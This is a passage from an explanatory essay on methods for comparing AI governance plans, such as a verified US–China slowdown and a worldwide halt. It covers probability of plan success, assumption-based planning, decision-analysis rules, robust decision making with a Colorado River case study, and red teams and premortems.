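0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

A plan that depends on eight conditions can be likely to fail even if each condition is likely to hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is 66%, and at 80% each it falls to 17%.

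The conditions probably aren't independent, though. For example, if capabilities improve smoothly, Google is also more likely to have enough time. If all eight conditions always held or failed together, the plan's chance of success would be 90%. At the other extreme, if no two ever failed together, the eight 10% risks would add up to 80%, leaving a 20% chance of success. The estimate also depends on how finely someone divides the plan. Splitting one 90% condition into two shouldn't change the plan's chance of success, but it will if someone gives each half 90% out of habit.

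Dickens says the whole plan fails if any one of the conditions fails, which seems too strong. If Google slightly misjudged which capabilities were dangerous, it might add its safeguards late without serious consequences. The plan also has a second line of defence, which is meant to limit the harm a misaligned model can do, and Dickens gives it credit for this.

The fifth condition is easier to meet than it looks because any one of three things would be enough. If a goal has n independent routes and each works with probability p, the chance that at least one works is

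1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If three independent routes each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, almost as good as a single condition with a 90% chance. But if the routes all succeed or fail together, the chance is still 50%.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. Suppose that all three routes need some warning before AI becomes dangerous, that the chance of getting this warning is 62.5%, and that each route then has an 80% chance of working. Each route still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 0.625 × (1 − 0.2³) = 0.62. Adding more routes that need the same warning couldn't raise it above 62.5%. When conditions tend to hold or fail together, a plan that needs all of them is more likely to succeed than if they were independent, and a plan that needs only one of several routes to work is less likely to.

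Dickens calls a plan "depth-first" if it follows one path and each step needs its own condition. He thinks people need such plans, but he also wants "breadth-first" ones, in which action X depends on condition A, action Y works without A but needs B, and action Z works without either but needs C. The plan can then still work if two of the three conditions fail. He also recommends looking for alternatives within each part of a plan, but he thinks breadth at the top level matters most.

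Google's plan has an obvious need for a fallback in case its first condition, that AI won't suddenly jump ahead, fails. Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, accepts that Google should plan mostly for gradual progress, but thinks it also needs to decide in advance what it would do after a sudden jump. The fallback can be much rougher than the main plan, but it should at least settle who can raise the alarm and what happens next, because people will be under great pressure not to raise it.

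Extra routes help only if people can follow them at the same time or switch between them quickly enough. When BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, tried to build its own plan, it found that many promising measures conflict. For example, restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, conflicts with giving more people access to powerful AI. The US also can't race China while halting AI development.

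Vague plans can also seem broader than they are, because a promise such as "We will adapt to whatever happens" appears to leave every route open. A route should count only if the planners have said what it is and what it needs.

### A procedure for comparing them

Reviewers can begin by describing every plan under the same headings. The parts of a whole plan, from its end point to its response to failure, are a reasonable first set. If only one plan describes its inspections, the others will have a visible blank under that heading, and readers are less likely to ignore the subject.

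Keeping the template short helps. BlueDot once tried to build a plan by dividing each risk into scenarios and each scenario into steps. About five risks led to 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of measures, which were extremely difficult to combine into a strategy.

Next, a supporter of each plan should fill in its gaps, because an opponent will tend to fill them with something stupid. Each supporter should get the same number of hours. If no supporter is available, whoever fills the gaps can follow BlueDot's advice to planners, which is to notice which kinds of plan they usually favour and then look for the strongest version of a kind they don't. Everyone should also work under the same constraints, so that nobody can rescue a plan by assuming China will be more cooperative.

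Some blanks will remain because nobody knows the answer, and these are better filled with a range. A zero would penalize authors for admitting a gap, and leaving the subject out would reward them for ignoring it. The AI Futures Project, for example, estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 3.5 and 8. If another plan relied on cutting compute but gave no figure for the slowdown, its author could use this range.

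Reviewers can then decide whether each gap is repairable or fatal. A gap is repairable if someone can fill it without breaking another part of the plan, and fatal if every way of filling it would break something essential.

Plan A lists many of its own gaps. It proposes limiting how persuasive AI can be, but doesn't settle the difference between teaching people something and talking them into it. The distinction is difficult, but a rough standard wouldn't ruin the rest of the plan. Plan A also proposes capping the number of robots with tradable permits, but leaves open how to measure a robot's performance. Another policy could replace the permits.

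Military AI is a more worrying gap because both of the obvious answers are dangerous. If the US and China agree not to build AI superweapons, one of them could cheat and gain an advantage, but without an agreement they might start an arms race that could destroy the planet. This gap may not be fatal to Plan A.

### Preparing for assumptions to fail

The next step is to list each plan's load-bearing assumptions. RAND, a US research organisation, developed a method for this while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out the method, and the term "load-bearing" comes from Dewar's later book of the same name.

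Dewar explains the method with a dinner date on a restaurant patio. The planner assumes, among other things, that the other person will come, that the weather will be nice and that the car will start. The assumptions to worry about are both load-bearing and vulnerable, meaning that events could plausibly overturn them. The planner then looks for three things:

- A signpost is a warning that an assumption is failing, such as a forecast of rain.
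- A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, such as getting an unreliable car repaired.
- A hedging action prepares for its failure, such as arranging to borrow a neighbour's car.

The evidence that this works is mostly anecdotal and comes from the people who developed it. Dewar says that a typical application turns up at least one or two unstated assumptions that the plan depends on and that could fail. In late 2000, for example, his team noticed that a manufacturing company was assuming the economy would keep booming. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had properly done so.

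Dewar and colleagues admit that following a single plan over time can't prove the method's worth "unless there is a competing parallel plan". They also say the method works best on mature plans, because a plan that is tentative or ignores limits on resources is less likely to reveal the assumptions behind its difficult trade-offs. This is a reason to fill in a plan's gaps before listing its assumptions. *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, a RAND study by Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues, uses the method to compare rival ways of fighting terrorism.

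Finally, the baseline should be judged the same way, because the default race also depends on assumptions, such as that companies can keep control of their AI systems.

The AI Futures Project has written two accounts of a race, the long *AI 2027* and the short Plan D scenario, but its members expect a race to end badly. A fair baseline would also include an account by someone who expects a race to go well, such as a company researcher who thinks AI will solve alignment in time.

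### Plan A and Plan S in the same template

The table applies the template to Plan A (the verified slowdown) and Plan S (the worldwide halt). Entries marked "Suggested" are the kind a sympathetic author might add.

| | Plan A | Plan S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End point | Superintelligence around 2040, if researchers have solved alignment | No date. Versions differ on what would end the halt, such as progress in alignment or more intelligent humans |
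| Actors | The US and China, then AI companies, chip makers and most other countries | The US and China, then the rest of the world |
| Sequence | Declare chips, inspect data centres, stop training, restart slowly, halt again in the mid-2030s for alignment research | Agree to halt, ban large training runs and research into better algorithms, keep using existing models, wait |
| Load-bearing assumptions | Neither country can hide much compute. Regulators recognise a dangerous AI before approving it | Governments can detect banned research. The halt lasts until it is safe to restart |
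| Signpost | Suggested: a government turns inspectors away | Suggested: small projects achieve more and more with little compute |
| Shaping action | Modify data centres so that they can serve customers but not train models | Suggested: limit the production of new AI chips |
| Hedging action | Destroy the compute built since the deal began | Suggested: continue alignment research in case the halt collapses |
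| Repairable gap | A standard for AI persuasion | Which condition should end the halt |
| Possibly fatal gap | Whether to limit AI superweapons | How to keep governments in the deal for long enough |
| Chance of adoption | 3% to 20% | Suggested: 1% to 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe if adopted | 15% to 30% | Depends on the chance that the halt lasts |

The suggested range for Plan S's adoption is wide because there are arguments in both directions. The two governments would have to give up more than under Plan A, but the rules would be simpler.

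Plan A has more published problems partly because its authors looked for them. Plan S would also need to address superweapons, since militaries could keep building weapons with existing AI.

The last blank matters most for comparing the plans once governments have adopted them. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the halt lasts as long as necessary, and 60% if it breaks down and the race resumes. If h is the chance that it lasts, the risk under Plan S is

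0.05h + 0.6(1 − h).

This equals 15%, the lowest estimate for Plan A, when h is about 82%, and 30%, the highest, when h is about 55%. Someone who accepts these numbers and gives the halt a 90% chance of lasting should prefer Plan S, while someone who gives it 40% should prefer Plan A. If h is between 55% and 82%, the answer depends on which estimate for Plan A is right. The 5% and 60% are only illustrations, but the calculation shows why Kokotajlo would move towards Plan S if he thought international deals could hold for decades.

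A supporter of Plan S could do much better than these suggestions by writing a full scenario, and the AI Futures Project has asked for one. It has also asked for scenarios about three other plans that might compete with Plan A:

- In a domestic-first version of Plan A, the US regulates its own companies strictly enough to make the risk of AI takeover acceptable. Other countries might do the same without a treaty, and if they don't, the US can seek one later.
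- Under GPU arms control, countries agree to limit their AI chips, much as they have limited weapons.
- A "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, would be an international project to develop the most advanced AI, with regulators keeping every other project well behind.

The team would also like to see versions of Plan A that change one major assumption. One version could answer Davidson's criticism by limiting compute instead of algorithms, which might also be easier to enforce. The team is also interested in plans that are worse than Plan A but easier to carry out.

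More scenarios won't satisfy people like the AI policy researcher Séb Krier, who is sceptical of the format itself. Readers would probably still trust each story more than they should. But if every plan had a vivid story, Plan A would have less of an advantage.

The AI Futures Project is considering fairly large prizes for useful follow-up work. Since its members prefer Plan A, some of that money should go to people who don't.

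## How does decision analysis rank plans under uncertainty?

Whether Plan S came out safer than Plan A depended on one unknown, the chance that a worldwide halt would last. Decision analysis is a set of methods for choices like this, where each option's result depends on facts nobody knows yet. People who disagree about the facts can also use it to check whether their disagreement affects the choice.

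### Setting up the choice

Analysts call each possible version of the facts a state of the world. The choice of plan shouldn't affect which state is true. Analysts can reasonably treat the difficulty of alignment as part of the state, because signing a treaty doesn't make superintelligence easier to align, though it might give researchers more time. An outcome is what happens when people carry out a particular plan in a particular state of the world.

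Suppose the options are a worldwide halt, a joint slowdown by the US and China, and a race, which is also the baseline. A good outcome means that humanity avoids extinction, an AI takeover and a world war. The numbers below are made up, and give the chance of a good outcome:

| Plan | Alignment is easy | Moderate | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halt | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Joint slowdown | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
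| Race | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The race does best if alignment is easy, because the companies would solve it in time and the plan doesn't depend on a treaty that could collapse. The halt does best if alignment is hard, but it still fails more often than not, because governments might abandon it before researchers solve alignment.

Kokotajlo's 15% risk for Plan A is an average over states like these. Two people who give different figures might disagree about the plan or only about how hard alignment is, and estimating the risk separately for each state shows which.

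Before assigning probabilities to the states, the analyst can look for dominance. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Suppose a joint slowdown without inspections had chances of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.20 in the three states. The slowdown with inspections does better in all three, so the analyst can drop the version without them. None of the plans in the table dominates another, so choosing between them requires deciding how much each state should count.

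### Expected value and break-even points

The usual way to do this is to give each state a probability. A plan's expected value is the average of its results, weighted by those probabilities:

expected value = p(easy) × v(easy) + p(moderate) × v(moderate) + p(hard) × v(hard).

If the states are equally likely, the slowdown has an expected value of (0.80 + 0.65 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.57. The halt has 0.53 and the race 0.45, so the slowdown ranks first.

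Equal odds depend on how the analyst divides up the states, so they aren't neutral. Suppose the analyst splits "hard" into "takes decades" and "practically impossible", keeps each plan's results the same in both, and gives all four states equal odds. The total probability of "hard" rises from 33% to 50% without any new evidence about alignment, and the halt wins by 0.51 to 0.49.

It is more useful to ask how high the probability of "hard" would have to be for the ranking to change. If h is that probability and the other two states share the rest equally, the halt and the slowdown are level when

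0.575(1 − h) + 0.45h = 0.725(1 − h) + 0.25h.

The solution is h = 0.43. The halt is better above this break-even probability, and the slowdown is better below it. Two people who put the chance that alignment is hard at 20% and 40% can therefore agree on the slowdown. Their disagreement would be a crux, meaning a factual disagreement that changes how they rank the plans, only if their estimates fell on opposite sides of 43%.

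Choosing the race requires much more confidence, because it beats the slowdown only if the probability that alignment is easy is above about 70%. The exact threshold is between 67% and 71%, depending on how the remaining probability is split between the other two states.

Regulators do something similar when they can't put a price on a rule's benefits. US budget guidance, quoted in the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), tells them to ask how small those benefits could be and still justify the rule. A very rough estimate of the benefits may then be enough to decide.

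### Choosing without probabilities

People who think that nobody can give sensible probabilities for a question like the difficulty of alignment can rank plans using rules that don't need probabilities.

The most cautious rule is to pick the plan with the best worst case. The worst cases are 0.45 for the halt, 0.25 for the slowdown and 0.05 for the race, so the halt wins. But "hard" is the worst state for all three plans, so the rule depends only on the last column. The halt would still win if its chances in the other two states were also 0.45. Puppe and Schlag (2006) call this focus on the worst state a central objection to the rule. They also found that a set of axioms from 1954 that people use to justify the rule does so only if the possible payoffs in different states overlap. If one state is always worse than the rest, someone can ignore that state completely without breaking the axioms.

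Another rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, uses regret. A plan's regret in a given state is the gap between its result and that of the best plan on the list:

regret = best result in that state − this plan's result.

| Plan | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halt | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Joint slowdown | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
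| Race | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Savage's rule is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret. Here that plan is the slowdown, because it doesn't fall far behind the best plan in any state.

Regret has the drawback of depending on which plans are on the list. Suppose somebody proposes dismantling the world's advanced chip factories. Governments would stick to this only if the danger were obvious to everyone, so the plan has a 0.70 chance of a good outcome if alignment is hard and a 0.20 chance otherwise. Its expected value is 0.37 and its largest regret is 0.70, both the worst of the four plans.

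But adding it changes the winner. The best result in the hard state is now 0.70 instead of 0.45, which adds 0.25 to the regret of every other plan in that state. The slowdown's largest regret rises from 0.20 to 0.45. The halt's regret in the hard state rises from 0 to 0.25, which is still less than its regret of 0.30 in the easy state. Its largest regret therefore stays at 0.30, and the halt wins.

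This violates Chernoff's condition, which is that the best choice from a long list should still be a best choice from any shorter list that includes it. (*Decisions Under Ignorance*, a University of Washington problem set, includes an exercise on constructing a similar case.) The halt is the best of the four plans but not of the original three. Someone who wanted a halt could therefore get one by proposing a drastic plan they never expected anyone to adopt. A dominated plan wouldn't have this effect, because it can't raise the best result in any state.

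*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) lists other problems with Savage's rule. For example, it can give too much weight to very unlikely disasters, and it counts a view held by one member of a group as much as a view held by all the others.

They also describe relative regret, which divides the regret by the best result available. Losing $100 matters more when the best strategy would have earned $200 than when it would have earned $1,000,000. In the original example with three plans, switching to relative regret makes the halt rank first. Its largest relative regret is 0.30/0.90 = 0.33, while the slowdown's is 0.20/0.45 = 0.44.

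Decision science has no consensus method for analysing uncertain catastrophes, according to Legal Planet's *Cost benefit analysis and deep uncertainty* (2022). Of these rules, the best-worst-case rule seems the least suitable for AI plans, since it ignores everything in the table except each plan's worst outcome. Regret is a useful check, especially if the analyst repeats it with different lists of plans. But expected value with break-even points is more informative, because it shows how confident people would have to be before changing their minds.

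### What would it be worth to know more?

Planners might be able to learn how hard alignment is before they choose a plan. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes the value of information as the benefit of finding out how an uncertainty such as this one turns out before making the decision.

Planners who knew for certain how hard alignment was would race if it was easy, slow down if it was moderate and halt if it was hard. If the three cases are equally likely, their chance of a good outcome would be (0.90 + 0.65 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.67. Without that information it is 0.57, so perfect information is worth 0.10. No research programme in this example could be worth more than that unless it also improved the plans.

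Real evidence is less reliable. Suppose researchers have a test for whether alignment is hard, and the test is right 80% of the time. A positive result raises the probability that alignment is hard from 33% to 67%, well above the break-even point, so the planners should halt. After a negative result, they should slow down. Following the test gives them a 0.60 chance of a good outcome, so the test is worth about 0.03.

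Information has value only if it could change a decision. A test that was right 60% of the time would therefore be worth nothing, because a positive result would raise the probability of "hard" only to 43%, the break-even point, where the planners would have no reason to switch.

The planners also have to be able to act on the test's results. If the test takes two years and the companies race in the meantime, the results might arrive too late. Even if they arrive in time, the loss from the delay could easily exceed 0.03.

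### When plans differ in more than one way

So far every outcome has been either good or bad, but people also care about other things, such as how soon they get the benefits of AI and who ends up with power. Multi-attribute scoring combines a plan's scores on several criteria into one total. The UK government guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* explains how to do it.

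For each criterion, the best plan scores 100, the worst scores 0, and the rest score in between. Suppose the benefits of AI would take 45 years to arrive under the halt, 15 under the slowdown and 5 under the race. The slowdown delivers them 30 years sooner than the halt, out of a possible 40, so it scores 75. Experts can use their judgement to score criteria that are harder to measure.

| Plan | Avoids catastrophe | Benefits arrive soon | Power stays widely shared |
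| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halt | 71 | 0 | 100 |
| Joint slowdown | 100 | 75 | 60 |
| Race | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The first column uses the expected values from earlier. The halt scores 71 because 0.533 is 71% of the way from 0.45 to 0.567.

The criteria then need weights, which people often get wrong. Avoiding catastrophe is more important than getting the benefits quickly, but its weight should also depend on how much the plans differ in their risk of catastrophe. The guide gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety matters a lot, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it shouldn't have much influence on the choice.

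Swing weights deal with this by measuring how much the difference between the worst and best options matters. For example, the assessors compare raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.45 to 0.57 with getting the benefits 40 years earlier. They give the most important swing 100 points and the others fewer. If the three swings get 100, 40 and 60 points, the weights are 50%, 20% and 30%. The slowdown then scores 83 in total, the halt 66 and the race 20.

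If the assessors dropped the race from the list of plans, they would have to weight the criteria again. The plans' chances of avoiding catastrophe would then differ by at most 3 percentage points instead of 12, so that criterion would deserve less weight, even though extinction would be just as bad.

Finally, they should try other weights. Someone who mainly fears tyranny might use 40%, 5% and 55%, and the halt would then beat the slowdown by 84 to 77. In the guide's own example, raising one weight from 50% to 60% and lowering two others reverses the top two options.

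A high score on one criterion can also make up for a low score on another, as the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) warns. An AI plan could make up for a higher risk of extinction by delivering benefits quickly, and not everyone would accept that trade. Assessors can prevent such trades by setting a minimum score for each criterion and removing any plan that falls below it. Each minimum has to be one that some plan can meet.

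### The plan to hope for and the plan to work for

All of these methods rank plans by how well they would turn out if somebody adopted them. Someone deciding what to campaign for also has to consider how much difference the campaign would make:

gain from advocacy = change in chance of adoption × (value of plan − value of baseline) + side effects.

Suppose an organisation can run only one campaign. It could campaign for the halt, the slowdown or a "careful race", in which the companies keep racing but governments make them spend more on safety. The careful race has an expected value of 0.50, against 0.45 for the ordinary race, and is much easier to achieve than the halt or the slowdown.

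| Campaign | Improvement over the race | Change in chance of adoption | Gain before side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint slowdown | 0.117 | 1 percentage point | 0.0012 |
| Halt | 0.083 | 1 percentage point | 0.0008 |
| Careful race | 0.050 | 4 percentage points | 0.0020 |

The organisation should hope for the slowdown but work for the careful race.

Side effects could reverse this. If politicians felt they had dealt with the problem after passing a few safety rules, the campaign for a careful race might lower the chance of a slowdown by 1 point. That would reduce its gain by 0.0012, to 0.0008, so the organisation should campaign for the slowdown after all. A campaign for a halt could instead make a slowdown more likely by making it look moderate. If it raised the chance of a slowdown by 1 point, its total gain would be 0.0020, the highest of the three.

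The formula uses the *change* in the chance of adoption, not the chance itself. The estimates of 5% to 20% for Plan A's adoption don't show how much another year of campaigning would raise that chance. A plan with a 2% chance might be a better cause than one with a 50% chance if few people are working on the less likely plan and a little effort could double its chance.

Whether a plan is adopted might also depend on how hard alignment is. Governments may agree to a slowdown only after a frightening accident, which would be more likely if alignment was hard. In that case, a slowdown beats a race by 0.20 instead of 0.117, and a halt beats a race by 0.40. Campaigners should therefore judge a plan by how well it would do in the situations where their work would affect whether it is adopted, and these situations may be worse than average.

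### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making for problems with deep uncertainty, where the parties don't know or can't agree on the probabilities, how the system works or how to value the outcomes. People using the method start with the plans and look for futures in which each would fail, whereas the usual approach is to predict the future and then choose the best plan for it. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the aim as using computers to make better decisions instead of better predictions.

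It works like this:

1. The people involved list the uncertainties they can't control, the actions they could take, the measures by which they would judge the results, and the possible relationships between all of these.
2. Analysts build a computer model and run each plan through a large number of possible futures, from hundreds to millions.
3. They calculate each plan's regret in each future, using the values of the different parties, and look for a plan whose regret is usually small.
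4. They search for futures in which that plan does badly, and work out what those futures have in common.
5. They improve the plan, often by adding a warning sign and a response to it, and then repeat the process.

Plans that adapt tend to do well because they don't depend on one forecast. In the AI example, the planners could begin with a slowdown, run the test that is right 80% of the time, and switch to a halt if the result is positive. If switching has no drawbacks, the chance of a good outcome is 0.76 when alignment is easy, 0.63 when it is moderate and 0.41 when it is hard. The largest regret falls from 0.20 to 0.14. This plan has a higher expected value than any fixed plan, although it isn't the best in any of the three states.

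Lempert and colleagues prefer to bring in probabilities late, when only a few important uncertainties remain, and then ask how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe an example from climate policy. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for cleaner technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions. They found that the combination beat the tax alone if there was at least a moderate chance of severe climate damage and at least a moderate chance that the economy breaks the classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale.

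### Testing the method on a river

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in the south-western US, and a warmer climate may leave it with much less water. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the river began a study of how to manage it until 2060. They used robust decision making to find out when the current system would fail and what to do about it.

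The team combined many possible patterns of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how managers would operate the system, which gave 23,508 futures. Some of the flows came from historical and ancient climate records and others from climate models. The team then simulated the river and its 12 main reservoirs month by month. One of the main goals was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, behind Hoover Dam, at least 1,000 feet above sea level.

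The system was vulnerable if the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and the flow also averaged below 13 million during an eight-year drought. These conditions had happened before. Managers can watch for them, so this result was more useful than a forecast.

The team then tested four packages of measures, such as desalination, reusing wastewater and conservation on farms. Each package was adaptive. Simulated managers watched the levels of two reservoirs and the flow over the previous five years, and started the next project on their list when conditions fell below a threshold. In futures with a declining water supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package that put more emphasis on the environment protected the lake less well but cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion. The team didn't say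 which package was worth the money, but the states went ahead with developing the measures they were least likely to regret.

Bloom extended the analysis in 2015. Keeping the current system caused a lot of regret in dry futures, as did building everything at once in wet ones. Adaptive strategies did reasonably well in both, though they still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. Bloom also found a break-even point at about a 30% chance of a severe decline in supply, where the measures in the study would probably not be enough and the region would need to consider bigger changes such as water markets.

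We can't know what would have happened without the study, so this doesn't prove that it led to better decisions. The study also didn't solve the problem. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (Smith, Zagona and colleagues, 2022) reports that the drought had been unexpectedly long and severe, and that planners still faced conflicting projections and priorities. But the study did turn an argument about the future climate into a list of conditions to watch for and projects to start.

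People planning for the AI transition would have a harder time. The river's managers had long records of its flow and a detailed model of the reservoirs. Nobody has comparable data on the transition, so a computer model of it would consist mostly of guesses. Running it 23,508 times would show what the guesses imply, which could be useful, but it wouldn't make them more accurate.

### Where the states could come from

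AI planners can take some of their states from scenarios that several groups have published for testing policies. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks. *The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, also has five, each with two possible endings.

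These sets can reveal states a planner has forgotten. The example so far assumes that superintelligence is on its way, but AI progress might stall by itself. Suppose the chance of a good outcome would then be 0.95 with a race, 0.90 with a slowdown and 0.80 with a halt. If the three original states share the remaining probability equally, the race beats the slowdown only if the chance of a stall is above 70%. That chance is a crux between people who worry about superintelligence and people who think it is decades away.

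A planner would have to adapt the scenarios before using them as states, though. The UK ones can overlap, and the real future could move from one to another, so it makes no sense to give them probabilities that add up to 100%. The Government Office for Science doesn't estimate their likelihoods. A planner could instead define the states by the uncertainties behind the scenarios, such as how fast AI improves and whether it remains controllable.

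Some of those uncertainties depend partly on which plan is chosen. The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible combinations of answers. One question is whether developers know a reliable way to align AI that is too advanced for humans to supervise. This is close to a proper state, although a plan that buys time for research could change the answer. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have signed a binding agreement to restrict AI. A planner can't treat this as a state when testing a plan to negotiate such an agreement. The UK team deliberately left out action by the UK government so that officials could test their own policies, but someone testing a treaty between the US and China would also have to leave out those two governments' actions.

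The share of scenarios a plan survives also shouldn't be treated as its chance of success. The Centre for Future Generations left out the case in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policy. This is a sensible way to choose warnings, but it makes the set more alarming than a representative sample would be.

The scenario sets also date quickly. The centre stopped updating its scenarios in April 2025. In one of them, "Plateau", progress had largely levelled off by late 2026, which hasn't happened.

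### When people dispute the values or the model

Robust decision making doesn't identify the best plan by itself. As Lempert and colleagues acknowledge, people usually end up with trade-offs and have to decide which futures and values matter most. In the Colorado study, the analysis could show how much more it would cost to protect Lake Mead, but the states still had to decide whether to pay.

One popular rule, robust satisficing, is to choose the plan that is good enough in as many futures as possible. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to approval voting, with each future as a voter who approves of every acceptable plan. But the result depends on what counts as acceptable. In the original table, if the minimum acceptable chance of a good outcome is 0.40, the halt wins because it passes in all three states. At 0.60, the slowdown wins because it passes in two. At 0.85, only the race passes,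 and only when alignment is easy.

Mogensen and Thorstad also raise the concern that measuring how many futures a plan can cope with implicitly relies on probabilities. To say that a plan works in "most" futures, an analyst has to decide how much each future counts, which looks a lot like deciding how likely it is. They think supporters of the method may have an answer. Still, an analyst who counts futures should explain how they chose those futures, just as they would explain a probability.

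Disputes about the model are more fundamental, because they change the numbers in the table. Someone who thinks a halt would usually collapse and lead to a race with more chips and less trust might lower the halt's chance of a good outcome in the hard state from 0.45 to 0.25. The slowdown would then dominate the halt, doing better in the easy and moderate states and equally well in the hard one. The probability that alignment is hard would no longer matter to the choice between them. Someone with more faith in treaties might instead raise the number above 0.55, which would give the halt the highest expected value even if the states were equally likely.

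These two people should be arguing about how long a halt would last, since they could argue for years about how hard alignment is without settling anything.

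## What do red teams and premortems contribute?

Decision analysis can rank plans only by the failures that somebody has thought of. If planners overlook a way their plan could fail, they will underestimate its risk, and even a careful calculation could rank the plans in the wrong order. A red team is a group assigned to find how a plan could fail or be defeated. Planners can also find some of these failures themselves, for example with a premortem, in which they assume their plan has failed and explain why.

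### How a red team examines a strategy

In AI, "red teaming" usually means trying to make a model do something it shouldn't, such as help with a bioweapon. Testers can try thousands of prompts and see which ones work. Planners can't test a strategy this way, because they can't repeatedly try out something like a treaty between the US and China. A red team for a strategy can only argue that the plan would fail, and the planners can always disagree, so a lot depends on how they set up the exercise.

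A red team's brief should specify which plan to attack and what counts as failure. An instruction like "Find the cheapest way for China to train a frontier model in secret" is harder to dodge than "Tell us what you think", which invites comments on everything.

The team also needs access to the planners' assumptions, calculations and drafts, or it will waste time guessing at them. It should be independent, so the planners shouldn't choose its members or control their next jobs. Its report should estimate how likely each failure is and how much damage it would do. Finally, so that the planners can't ignore the report, they should have to respond in writing to every serious finding by changing the plan, accepting the risk or explaining why the team is wrong.

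Plan A has had some informal red teaming. Tom Davidson raised his main objection when he commented on a draft, and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, also criticised the plan while the team was writing it, Mowshowitz reports. Both then published their disagreements.

The AI Futures Project also attacked its own plan. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team imagined a secret Chinese AI project underneath a hydroelectric power station and worked out how much power it would need, how smuggled chips would reach it and how quickly its AI would improve. They concluded that it would be too small to overtake the open projects within a couple of years, though it could become dangerous over decades. The exercise was useful, but people who test their own plan are likely to concentrate on dangers they already had in mind.

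### Four related exercises

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*. In a premortem, the leader asks the team to imagine that the plan has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure and takes turns reading them out, and the planners use the list to improve the plan. People who would otherwise feel disloyal raising doubts can look clever by explaining the imagined failure.

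In devil's advocacy, someone argues against a plan whether or not they believe the arguments. In dialectical inquiry, one group presents a plan and its assumptions, another builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two groups debate. Cosier says the fundamental difference is that only dialectical inquiry needs a specific alternative, and suggests that planners might get the benefits of examining their assumptions without one. People comparing whole AI plans already have the alternatives, so dialectical inquiry takes them little extra work.

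Analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, is a method for working out what is true rather than what to do. Analysts list the possible explanations and the evidence, mark which evidence is inconsistent with which explanation, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. Suppose inspectors wanted to know whether China was hiding a large data centre. They would learn almost nothing from a Chinese denial, because China would deny it whether or not it was hiding one. An unexplained gap in a power station's output would be more informative, because it is harder to reconcile with compliance.

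### Do these methods work?

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students recommend a strategy for a company in a case study. Some groups used devil's advocacy, some used dialectical inquiry and the rest talked until they reached a consensus. Both kinds of structured argument led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But the students in the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to work together again.

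*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups that argued did significantly better than their average member, while consensus groups didn't. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches to Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found that structured argument also helped fast-rising middle managers, so the benefit isn't limited to students.

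Other researchers compared the two methods with following an expert's recommendation. By 1984 the results conflicted, as *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* noted. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy beat the expert approach, but the case for dialectical inquiry was weaker. Valacich and Schwenk summarised past research more favourably in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, saying it showed that each method improves on the expert approach.

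It also seems to matter whether critics believe their own objections. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that sincere dissenters stimulated better thinking than people assigned to play devil's advocate, in all three versions of the role tested. In a related experiment, an assigned devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more reasons for what they already believed. These experiments measured the ideas people had, not whether they made good decisions.

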